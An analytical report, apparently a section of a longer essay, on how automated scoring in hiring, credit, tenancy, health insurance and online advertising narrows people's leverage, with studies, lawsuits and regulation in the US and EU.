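Amazon makes a similar point about sellers. When it first let other companies sell on its site in 1999, it put them in separate sections that few shoppers visited. It then listed their offers beside its own. Other sellers now account for over 60% of sales, and Amazon says they include about 500,000 independent American businesses. Many of them could not have built a national shop and delivery network themselves.

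That access is real, but it gives a seller little protection once the business depends on it. The FTC quotes one seller on Amazon's rising fees: "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it." A company that uses Amazon to add a few sales to its own shop can leave if the terms get worse, but one that makes 90% of its sales there has to accept the new terms or shrink to a tenth of its size.

Amazon depends on these sellers as a group, much as Uber depends on its drivers, because it would lose more than half of its sales if they all left. But the sellers would find it even harder than the drivers to act together. Hundreds of thousands of businesses compete for the same Buy Boxes, so if one leaves, another takes its place. Competition law also restricts agreements among independent companies to boycott a platform or fix their prices.

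## Automated résumé screening and AI interviews

Recruiters rarely have time to study every application, so many employers use software to rank them, and some now also use it to conduct interviews. Applicants depend on these rankings much as Amazon's sellers do, because a recruiter may never read an application near the bottom of the list. Most employers say that a person still decides whom to hire, but the software may have greatly narrowed the choice by then.

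### From application to decision

An application can pass through software at four stages, and in principle a person can overrule it at each one.

| Stage | What the software does | How a person can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Turns the résumé into a record of jobs, dates and skills | Open the original résumé |
| Ranking | Scores the record against the job description | Switch off the scoring, move the cut-off, or read below it |
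| Interview | Asks questions and records the answers | Listen to the recording or interview the applicant again |
| Decision | May recommend certain candidates | Choose someone else |

People have the least practical control at the ranking stage. Suppose 400 people apply and a recruiter has time to read 40 résumés. She can reject a weak candidate whom the software ranked 12th, but she probably won't find a strong one ranked 300th, or learn of the mistake, because she never opens that résumé.

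Many estimates of how common AI hiring tools are come from companies that sell hiring products. HireVue, which sells interview software, says seven in ten companies use AI in recruitment and other personnel work, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) repeats a claim from court filings that over 80% of American employers use such tools. Far fewer let software reject candidates without human involvement. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a résumé-writing service, in which 21% of companies did so.

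Job applicants don't always know whether AI has evaluated them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) surveyed 1,919 job seekers from an online panel. Of these, 74.9% said AI had evaluated them before, and 12.6% weren't sure. The panel does not represent job seekers in general.

An employer can also own the software without using it to score anyone. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, faces a lawsuit over its screening tools. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's claim that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers covered by the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on any of the disputed features. Workday has an interest in a low number, but the difference between owning the software and using it is a good reason to distrust the higher estimates.

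### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested automated interviews on real job applicants. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

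The agent told applicants that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Of every 1,000 applicants, 97 received an offer after an AI interview and 87 after a human one, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. Most of both gains came from the extra offers, but among people who accepted an offer, the AI group was still about 6% more likely to start and to stay for a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired.

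Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of PSG's recruiters predicted the AI interviews would be of lower quality. But the AI covered more of the required topics on average, and applicants' answers had more of the features that predict an offer after a human interview. Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, however, and may have judged the AI's interviews more generously than their own. They gave fewer low scores and more medium ones to people the AI had interviewed, and relied more on the language test when assessing them.

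Of the applicants offered a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Convenience is a likely reason, since the AI was always available. The AI also phoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have raised the figure. People who picked the AI had lower test scores on average. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, and 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to a machine. However, 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of the human group.

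The result may not extend far beyond jobs like these. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that automated interviews can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. Speaking well is part of a call-centre job but matters less for an accountant. The researchers also disclose that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, a possible conflict of interest.

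Software conducted entire interviews in place of PSG's recruiters, but the firm still needed recruiters to judge the results. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one. Recruiters did not judge every applicant, because PSG's software scored online applicants by how much detail they had entered and screened out those below a threshold before any interview.

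### What a name changes

Researchers test screening software for bias by giving it identical résumés with different names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that turn text into numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The tests used more than 500 real résumés, more than 500 job descriptions and 120 names. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and female-associated names did significantly better in 11.1%.

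The 85.1% is the share of tests that favoured White names, not the size of the advantage. The result also depends on how researchers choose the names. Some names appear far more often than others in training data, and when Wilson and Caliskan changed how they adjusted for this, the race favoured in most tests could switch.

None of the 13 newer chatbot models tested in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) significantly favoured job candidates with White names, and nine favoured those with Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. Each of these models, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, deciding whether to call them back for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named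 one 443 times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in callbacks. A field experiment on human hiring at large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

Developers therefore seem able to change how biased their models are, though Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023 to compare with the rest. They also did not test the kind of ranking model in the earlier audit, so their result is little evidence that such a model is unbiased. Bias can also appear at a later step. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for the women, so an audit that checked only callbacks would miss the pay gap.

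### Whether reviewers resist a biased recommendation

Employers usually present human review as the safeguard against such biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested human review with 528 Americans recruited online. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so choosing three qualified candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other.

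Without AI advice, participants choosing candidates for high-status jobs picked two White candidates about 49% of the time. The researchers then added simulated recommendations, some with biases copied from real models. When the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When it recommended only White candidates, participants followed it 90% of the time, and about as often when it recommended only non-White candidates. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them.

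This is good evidence that human approval does not remove bias. It is weaker evidence that people will accept an obvious mistake by software, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Someone choosing among four equally qualified candidates loses nothing by taking a suggestion, and the choice does not harm the employer. The bias shows up only across many decisions, and each participant saw just a few. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time may be in the same position.

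The University of Washington (2025) reported in a press summary that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, which makes the remedy less certain.

The recruiters at PSG had recordings, transcripts and test scores, but no hiring recommendation from the interviewer. Having recruiters decide this way may preserve human judgment better than asking them to approve a shortlist, although it takes more of their time.

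### When applicants use models too

Applicants now use language models to write their applications, and the models that screen applications may favour those written this way. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that models favoured résumés they had written over those by people or other models, even when the content was equally good. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If 10% of people who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be. Applicants would then gain an advantage unrelated to the job by guessing which model the employer uses.

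Tailoring a cover letter to one job used to take effort, so employers could treat that effort as a sign of a good worker. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines this signal on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

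Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated hiring with the written signal completely removed. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In practice, the effects would probably be smaller for employers who can check degrees or hold interviews. Simulated wages also fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker hires. Employers ended up slightly better off and workers worse off, which suggests why employers might not try to restore the old system.

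An applicant can't fix this alone by writing her own cover letter, because employers can't tell that she wrote it. Nobody intended to make these letters worthless, but employers now have less reason to read them and more reason to buy automated tests and interviews.

### Ten employers with one score

Applicants can be worse off when many employers use the same screening tool, even if the tool is reasonable for each employer. Suppose ten employers each reject a candidate with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they all rely on one shared score, they all reject the same candidates, and the chance is 30%. Each employer rejects 30% of candidates in both cases, so none would notice anything odd in its own records.

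Human decisions are not fully independent either, because a weak résumé looks weak to everyone. A string of rejections also proves little in a market where most applications fail. If ten employers each independently rejected 90% of applicants, a candidate who applied to all ten would have a 35% chance of being rejected by every one. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, says he received between 80 and 100 rejections. If every application had an independent 3% chance of success, about one in 20 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time.

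Direct evidence of overlap would require one person's scores from many employers, and Aylin Caliskan, who worked on both University of Washington studies, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible". The indirect evidence is mixed. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday, but Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to configure them. Two of the features also compare an application with a particular job, so the same person can score well for one vacancy and badly for another. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) also found that some of the applications a system selected were not selected when the researchers repeated the same screening.

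Screening models from different suppliers may not assess applicants independently. In Gao and colleagues' audit, models from several competing companies had small biases in the same direction on both race and gender, which suggests that models trained in similar ways can share faults.

I think the mechanism is plausible, but its present size is unknown. It would matter for structural disempowerment because applicants have little leverage. Uber drivers can withhold their work by logging off together, but someone rejected by every employer has no work to withhold, even if those employers badly need workers.

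### Lawsuits and audit laws

Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. The case matters for shared tools because he sued the software's supplier rather than the hundreds of employers that used it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but ruled that Workday could count as an employer under the law. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. The claim was open to those who had applied through Workday since September 2020, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

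In June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to dismiss the claims. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she let people outside California sue under the state's discrimination law because they allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations there. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises gaps in employment, which can disadvantage people who have been ill. Lin has not yet certified a class, although ITPro reported that the ruling approved a class action.

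On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse certification and to break up the age group. It argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the features. That is a fair objection to blaming the software for every rejection, but it does not show that both kinds of employer rejected people at the same rate. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates. If Workday wins on certification, applicants may have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford.

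New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, instead requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary. The audit compares results by sex and race but not by age or disability, so it would miss much of what Mobley alleges. The city's rules also exclude tools whose output is only one factor among several and carries no more weight than the others. An employer can therefore decide its tool is exempt because recruiters have the final say, even if they nearly always follow the score. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

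The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties to assess it before use and monitor it afterwards. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that regulation has largely neglected how AI recommendations can override a reviewer's own judgment. The AI Act is a partial exception, because it requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice when they are relying on the output out of habit. That duty is among those now postponed.

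## Automated scores in credit, insurance and renting

Banks, landlords and insurers use scores much as recruiters do, to sort more people than their staff could assess one by one. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, a tenant score estimates how likely they are to pay the rent, and an insurer's model estimates what a customer or a claim will cost. These scores have taken over much of the work of loan officers and clerks, who could be slow, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, so the software has to be compared with them, not with a perfect judge.

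### From data to a refusal

A credit bureau collects records of people's debts and payments. Its software predicts a new applicant's risk of default from the share of past borrowers with similar records who failed to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off it chooses, and may charge more interest to those just below it.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply for a €5,000 loan. The lender earns €400 if a borrower repays and loses €3,000 if the borrower defaults. The software predicts a 2% risk of default for 500 applicants, 5% for 300, 10% for 100 and 25% for the last 100, and these predictions prove accurate.

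| Highest risk the lender accepts | Loans | Defaults | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 450 | €166,000 |
| 5% | 800 | 25 | 165 | €235,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 35 | 75 | €241,000 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | €196,000 |

The lender earns most by refusing only the riskiest 100, although 75 of them would have repaid. If it tightens the cut-off from 10% to 5%, it avoids ten defaults and turns away another 90 people who would have repaid. The change costs the lender only €6,000, or 2.5% of its profit, so a cautious manager might well make it. The lender also never finds out who the 90 were, because people without a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

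The lender could instead charge the riskiest applicants more. To break even on them, it would have to earn €1,000 on each loan they repaid, and the higher payments might push some of them into default.

American law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. If the score is a sum of points, the software can list the criteria on which the applicant lost the most points, such as length of credit history. She then knows what counted against her, but not where the cut-off was or why the lender put it there.

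### SCHUFA's scores

SCHUFA, a private company founded in 1927, is Germany's best-known credit bureau. It says it holds data on 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. According to *Schufa-Score darf nicht maßgeblich für Kreditwürdigkeit sein* (2023), an article on the telecoms site teltarif, SCHUFA has about 10,000 business partners and answers an average of 320,000 enquiries a day. It has data on when people open current accounts or take out loans, but not on what they earn.

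A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Bundestages) argues that credit checks protect consumers from taking on too much debt and keep borrowing cheap by reducing defaults.

Under its older system, SCHUFA calculates a new score each time a business asks, and the result can depend on the business's industry. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man who asked for his data in 2023 and received a table of the scores SCHUFA had supplied over the previous twelve months. In the scores given to one bank, his predicted chance of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA's letter did not explain the differences.

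### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

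It was unclear who, if anyone, had to comply when one company calculated the score and another used it. A German woman, whom court papers call OQ, asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

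The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Under the ruling, EU law prohibits such scoring unless one of the three exceptions applies.

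SCHUFA welcomed the judgment and said most of its customers considered the score important but rarely decisive on its own. If so, many refusals fall outside the ruling, but an applicant cannot easily check how her bank uses the score.

### A €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The bureau later gave her information showing a very good credit standing, and told her only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". A court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act on it.

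In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested that the bureau could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. In the lending example, this might mean telling an applicant that two more years of credit history would have reduced her predicted risk from 12% to 9%, below the 10% cut-off.

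The court also rejected Austria's general rule that a request fails if answering it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This compromise is workable, but CK had sought an explanation about a €10 contract for more than five years.

### What changed in Germany

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA's older scores. It overturned rulings in the claimants' favour because the lower court had not established that the scores had determined any particular contract. But it also made this easier to prove. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) reports that a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that a refusal followed at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless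 SCHUFA rebuts this. SCHUFA called the outcome a success, but the court indicated that SCHUFA's 2023 letters would not have been an adequate explanation if the claimants were entitled to one.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) goes further by adding section 37a to the German data protection law, with effect from 20 November 2026. The section gives scoring the legal basis that Article 22 requires, but bans the use of age, sex, names, addresses, social media data and payments into or out of bank accounts. On request, a scoring company must tell an applicant which data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the most important ones, and who received the score. The applicant does not have to prove a refusal first, and can also contest a decision based on the score and have a person decide.

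The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the absolute ban on address data and said the draft would not provide legal certainty. Bitkom has a point about certainty, because section 37a does not define address data. Courts might have to decide, for example, whether SCHUFA may count how long someone has lived at the same address.

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, and consumers see the same number as businesses. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new score, and SCHUFA expected about half to do so by the end of 2026. The old score is due to disappear by the end of 2028.

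Some consumers object to the score even though its criteria are now public. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collects complaints from the federation's advice centres. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. A 22-year-old objected that the score penalised him for short contracts and a short credit history, which are normal at his age. Others lost points for switching to cheaper providers, and some felt pressure to keep contracts they would otherwise have ended. vzbv chose striking cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. Scores on the old and new scales also can't be compared directly.

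### Whether automation narrows racial gaps

The best evidence in favour of automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small American businesses during the pandemic. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell et al., 2024) found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from highly automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they began lending more to Black-owned firms. Differences in how firms applied, their existing bank relationships and fraud rates could not fully explain the pattern.

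But lenders in this programme bore no credit risk, because the government guaranteed the loans, so they did not need to predict who would default. The study therefore shows the benefits of removing prejudice from the process and making small loans cheaper to handle. It does not test whether a default score is fair.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) used records of American mortgages to compare default predictions from a traditional statistical model and a machine-learning model that can find more complicated patterns. The machine-learning model predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from it. In a simulated market, it widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

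Better predictions can widen the racial gap in what borrowers pay, without any error or intent. Suppose the old model gives two borrowers a 5% risk each, and the new one correctly separates them into 3% and 7%. The first now pays less and the second more. If a history of low wages and little wealth has put more Black borrowers at higher risk, the racial gap grows as the model improves. Fuster and co-authors attributed most of the change to the new model's greater flexibility in predicting risk, and less of it to other data serving as a proxy for race.

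In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain few past loans. A more sophisticated formula can't supply the missing information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals between these borrowers and others.

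This finding suggests that Germany's new rules have a drawback. Regular rent and wage payments in a bank account might help someone with no loan history show that she is reliable, but section 37a keeps account payments out of the score. Many people would accept this to stop a credit bureau from seeing everything they spend.

### A tenant's score in Massachusetts

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. The *Guardian* reported that SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, scored her 324, below the 443 needed for the flat. She sent references from earlier landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time for years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

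Louis and others sued SafeRent for discrimination. They argued that its score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders. SafeRent responded that landlords made the decisions, much as SCHUFA had said of banks, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether its score was discriminatory. It also agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless independent experts had validated the score for that group. The settlement changed how every landlord who used SafeRent's score screened voucher holders, which a case against one landlord could not have done.

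### Predicting how long a patient needs care

Health insurers also use software when deciding whether to pay for care. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined three large insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of public health insurance for older Americans. In 2020, UnitedHealthcare, the largest, refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In 2022, it refused 22.7%.

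Denials rose while the company was automating more of its reviews. The Senate staff also found that one test of an automated system led to faster reviews and more denials. But the timing alone doesn't prove that software caused the overall increase, because managers may also have tightened the criteria.

In 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict, which uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care. The families claim that it has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten appeals succeeded. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients who are refused coverage appeal. That is two in every 1,000, of whom one or two would win, so the appeals are weak evidence about the other 998.

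UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. The company says it follows Medicare's criteria when deciding what to cover, and that the Senate report misrepresented its practices. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let a claim for breach of contract proceed, because the insurer had promised in its documents that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether the company had broken that promise.

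### Loan officers, clerks and case managers

Before automated scoring, the people who made these decisions were not reliably fair. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell et al., 1996), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study of mortgage applications from 1990, found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. Other economists disputed the quality of the data, but it would be hard to argue that loan officers' discretion generally protected minority applicants.

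Automation has not removed racial and ethnic gaps in mortgage pricing. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers of equal risk. On one major type of mortgage, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones. On government-insured loans, it was smaller at online lenders in some of the years studied.

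A loan officer who misjudged an applicant could hear her explanation and change his mind, and an officer at another bank might disagree with him. When lenders share a score, many may repeat the same error, as employers can when they share a screening tool. But investigators can rerun a score on thousands of cases to look for bias, which they could not do with a loan officer's intuition.

Even when a person is involved in a decision, they may have little room to disagree with the software. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the software had predicted. For a 20-day prediction, the margin was less than five hours. A case manager who thought a patient needed another week had to either miss her target or try to end the stay sooner than she thought right.

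This is a fairly close precursor of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, even though the staff remain. An insurer that needs only its reviewers' signatures can ignore their objections, just as a ministry can ignore its clerks' objections once it has replaced them with software. Refused patients and borrowers also have little leverage, since the lender in the example loses only €6,000 by turning away 90 good customers. Section 37a gives Germans a right to have a person decide, but it does not specify how free that person must be to depart from the score.

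## Automated advertising and web traffic between machines

Advertising software also scores people, but it does so while a web page loads, and a mistake usually costs the advertiser less than a cent. Nobody reviews the individual decisions because there are too many. According to Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*, 102 companies bought the 23.1 billion ad views in one industry benchmark for the third quarter of 2026, paying about three-quarters of a cent for each.

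By some counts, software requests more web pages than people do. If programs bought advertisements that only other programs saw, part of the economy would be running without serving anyone. Some advertising does work this way, but probably much less than the traffic figures suggest.

### One space on one page

Suppose a woman opens a news article about hiking, and the page has space for an ad. Programs belonging to several companies auction the space before she reads the headline. A supply-side platform sells space for publishers, and a demand-side platform buys it for advertisers. The times below are illustrative, though bidders commonly get about 100 milliseconds to answer.

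| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Her browser begins to load the article, and code on the page offers the space to several supply-side platforms |
| 20 ms | They send many demand-side platforms a description of the page, her device, her rough location and often an identifier for her browser |
| 20–120 ms | Each demand-side platform looks up what it knows about her, estimates how likely she is to buy something, and bids or declines |
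| 120 ms | Bidding closes, and the publisher's ad server picks a winner from the best bids |
| 200 ms | Her browser fetches the winning ad |
| Over 1 second | A verification company's code checks whether at least half of the ad stayed on screen for a full second |

One bidder works for a company that earns $40 on each pair of walking boots. If its software estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that the ad will lead to a sale, showing the ad is worth 0.8 cents, or $8 per thousand views. In most of these auctions the winner pays what it bid, so the software might bid below that value, at $6 per thousand. If the viewer had looked at the same boots the day before, the software might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance and bid several times as much. Every bid that meets the deadline competes on price, so bidders don't race to be first as fast traders do on stock exchanges.

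People at the boot company choose the budget and the objective, and later see a report of the results. The average campaign in 2023 ran on 44,000 websites, so they could have looked at only a small fraction of the sites where their ads appeared.

### Where the advertiser's money goes

That average comes from the *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), in which the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, traced $123 million of spending by 21 companies. The ANA now publishes a quarterly benchmark, and the latest edition covers $175.5 million.

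| What each $1,000 paid for | 2023 study | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the buying and selling platforms and for data | $290 | $285 |
| Ads that software could not measure | $150 | $191 |
| Ads that did not count as visible | $95 | $89 |
| Ads on sites built to carry advertising | $100 | $4 |
| Views by bots, and other invalid traffic | $5 | $1 |
| Ads that met all the criteria | $360 | $431 |

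The 2026 column adds up to $1,001 because of rounding. Neither column includes the fees advertisers pay their agencies, so the full cost of the middlemen is higher. The two groups of advertisers also differ, so the comparison is rough.

People may well have seen many of the ads that software could not measure, so the ANA's 2023 statement that only 36 cents of each dollar effectively reached the consumer makes the system look worse than the evidence shows. On internet television, for example, the price of a thousand ads rose by 2% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the price of a thousand ads that met the criteria rose by almost 20%. Nearly all of that difference came from an increase in the unmeasured share of spending, from 16.9% to 24%, so viewers may have watched just as many ads as before.

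Advertisers have had trouble getting data about their own ads. Of the 67 companies that wanted to join the 2023 study, 46 dropped out because they could not overcome the legal and other obstacles to obtaining it. Although the companies paid for the ads, the platforms between them and the publishers held the data, much as Uber holds the data on its drivers' fares.

Much of the reach this software provides may be worth little. In 2017 the bank JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites carrying its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, and its results did not get worse. Later evidence on shorter site lists is mixed. ANA (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026, the more efficient half of advertisers used about 19,000 fewer sites and apps than the other half. One quarter later, according to Digiday, the more efficient half used nearly 26,000 more than the other half.

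### Sites built to carry ads

Made-for-advertising sites buy visitors cheaply and show them as many ads as possible. Suppose a site pays three cents for each person who clicks on a sensational headline elsewhere on the web. It splits a thin article into a slideshow and shows each visitor 30 ads at $2 per thousand. It earns six cents per visitor, three more than it paid. Many of these sites remove most of the ads when someone types in their address directly, so an advertiser who checks may find a fairly normal page.

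The visitors are real people, so this is not fraud in the usual sense. Bidding software favoured the sites because they scored well on what it measured: their ads counted as visible, few visitors were bots, and a thousand views cost 25% less than elsewhere. But the research firm Jounce Media found that the ads were at least 50% less likely to get credit for a sale. At a 25% discount, a budget buys a third more views. If each view is half as likely to produce a sale, the advertiser still gets a third fewer sales from that budget, while its report shows more visible ads for the same money.

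These sites grew from about 5% of web ad auctions in early 2020 to nearly 30% by mid-2023. Before the ANA published its first findings that June, only 8% of the companies it surveyed tracked their spending on them. Trade bodies then agreed on a definition, and agencies and technology firms began offering ways to block the sites. By the third quarter of 2025, ANA (2025) put their share of spending at 0.39%. It rose to 1.3% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 0.4% in the third.

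Advertisers therefore corrected a bad objective fairly quickly once they knew about it, without a new law. The benchmark can't show how far the correction spread, because it covers only companies that have obtained their records and check them. A small firm that does neither may still be paying for ads on slideshow pages.

### Views that nobody sees

In advertising fraud, a program imitates a human reader. It opens a page in an ordinary browser, scrolls down and perhaps moves the pointer. Each page it opens triggers auctions for the ad space, an advertiser pays for the views, and the site's owner collects the money. No person sees the ads, although every program in the auction may be working as intended.

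Measured fraud is low, at about $1 of every $1,000 in the latest ANA benchmark. In Switzerland, the *Digital Ad Trust Report* put the share of ads loaded by non-humans at 0.47% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.36% in the previous quarter. On desktop computers it nearly doubled, to 0.92%. The Swiss figures come from publishers, who use different measuring tools and have an interest in a low number.

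Detection software can count only the fraud it recognises. If a program passes as a person, the software counts the program's views as human, so the true fraud rate must be higher than the measured one by an unknown amount.

### Why counts of bots disagree

Estimates of automated traffic across the whole web are far higher than these fraud rates. The trade site PPC Land reports that by early June 2026, bots made 57.4% of requests for HTML, the basic file of a web page, on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* put bots at 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. But TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* used Cloudflare's figures for all types of web requests and found a bot share of only about 35%.

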